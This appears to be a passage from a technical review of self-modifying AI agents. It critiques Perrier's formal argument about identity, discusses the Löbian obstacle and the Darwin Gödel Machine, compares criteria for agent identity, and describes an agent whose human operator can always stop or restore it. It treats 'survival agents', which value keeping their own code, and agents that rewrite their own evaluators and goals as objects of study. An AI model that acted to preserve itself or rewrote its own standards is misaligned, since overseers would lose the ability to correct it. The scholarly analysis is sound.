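Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system can modify itself only if the modification leaves something unchanged, because otherwise no determinate object undergoes the change. Perrier calls the unchanged structure a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Theories of superintelligence often imagine a system that can rewrite its evaluators, its model of itself and even the tests for whether it is still the same system. Perrier concludes that such a system may undermine the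 lasting identity those theories assume.

The paper represents the possible states of a system as vectors and uses three operators on them:

- U updates the state.
- D attaches a different number to each part of the state that the system distinguishes.
- R builds the system's description of itself out of D.

Two operators commute if their order makes no difference. Perrier defines a supplement for U as any operator that commutes with U. A criterion of identity is a projector Π, an operator that keeps one part of the state and removes the rest. The system has unconditional identity if some non-trivial Π commutes with U, D and R.

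The main theorem concerns a description R that is built from D and from operators that commute with U. It states that

UR − RU = Σⱼ Aⱼ (UD − DU) Bⱼ

for some operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ. If U doesn't commute with D, then it doesn't commute with R either, unless the terms happen to cancel. Perrier's class A contains the systems in which U commutes with none of the projectors that pick out the labelled parts, and R is built in this way.

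A system with two states, W and I, is enough to test the definition. Let D give W the label 1 and I the label 2, let U swap the two states, and let R equal D. Starting from W, labelling and then swapping gives 1 × I, while swapping and then labelling gives 2 × I. So D and U don't commute, and the system belongs to class A.

But the swap hasn't changed D, which still labels W as 1 and I as 2. A lamp that switches itself on and off would also belong to class A. The condition shows only that the state has moved from one labelled part to another, whereas the philosophical argument requires the system to have rewritten how it tells the parts apart.

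Perrier also proves that the system's description of its new state differs from the updated version of its old description. In the example, these are 2 × I and 1 × I. Perrier compares the result to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but it is less serious than a contradiction because the system's label is only out of date, and the system can replace it by describing itself again.

A system in class A can even have an unconditional identity. In one example, each program has a serial number, 1 or 2, so there are four states, and D labels all four differently. The update swaps W and I but keeps the serial number. It moves every state, so U commutes with none of the four projectors, and the system is in class A. Yet the projector that keeps the states with serial number 1 commutes with U, D and R. Perrier writes that such a projector is unavailable "in general", which allows for exceptions,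 but the exceptions include ordinary systems with a part that never changes.

The step from superintelligence to class A also has a gap. Perrier reasons that a maximally adaptive system can change any of its parts, so no part is preserved by every update. Class A requires the stronger condition that a single update preserves none of the labelled parts. A system might replace its evaluator in one update and its self-model in the next, so that both parts change even though each update leaves one of them intact.

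Perrier cites the Löbian obstacle as a closely related pattern. But Fallenstein and Soares' agent runs into that obstacle because its successor keeps the same theory as its standard. Switching to a weaker theory relieves the problem for a while.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is further from class A than Perrier suggests, because its benchmark and its procedure for choosing parents stay fixed. Perrier considers it close to class A because it changes its policies together with the framework that selects them.

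A weaker version of Perrier's claim is sound. To say whether a rewrite made things better, we need a standard that applies both before and after it. The hedonistic agent lacks one, because its standard changes with each rewrite. Its value equation still has a definite solution and the agent can keep running, but it loses its original goal.

### Whether the successor is the same agent

Once the agent's boundary can shift, Orseau and Ring ask which part of the world's computation defines the agent's identity. It might be the initial program or the utility function, for example. They add that what it means for an agent to live or die depends on the answer, and they leave the question open. The models suggest several criteria, which disagree about simple cases:

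| Criterion | W becomes Program 2 | S installs I | A fault turns W into I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | no | no | no |
| Same behaviour from now on | yes | no | no |
| Installed by its predecessor | yes | yes | no |
| Scored by the same utility function | yes | yes | yes |

The table assumes that W itself installs Program 2. If a technician installed it instead, the answer under the third criterion would be "no", although the agent's behaviour would be the same.

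The survival agent uses the first criterion. This works in the 2011 model, where the agent's memory isn't part of its code. In the 2012 models, the program stores its percepts in its own text, so an agent would count as dead under this criterion as soon as it stored one. Requiring only that the "heart" in Orseau and Ring's cellular automaton stay intact is more practical, because everything around the heart may change. The designer still has to choose the heart's pattern, and an intact heart doesn't guarantee that the rest of the agent does anything useful.

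Designers of working systems can define an agent's identity themselves. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile. The agent's constitution defines it as "one entity with an unbroken history". The agent can't delete or demote the constitution's first five principles, which form its core, and it can't delete its identity profile. Several models review each change. A human operator can always stop the agent, replace it or restore an earlier version.

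These rules combine two criteria, a continuous history and a protected text. If someone copied the agent to a second machine, both copies would have the same past and core, so the criteria alone would not determine which is the original. A separate rule requires a single unified identity. The protected core preserves only the words of the constitution, so replacing the language model that reads them could change the agent's behaviour, as with any harness.

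The value equations can be used without settling the question of identity, unless the utility function depends on it. The realistic recursion assigns W a value of 8 because of what W will do, and would assign the same value to an unrelated program that did the same work. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system might spread itself over many computers, so that no single entity plays the role of the agent. Such a system could still compare expected utilities, but the designer of a survival agent would first have to decide which of those computers has to keep the original code.
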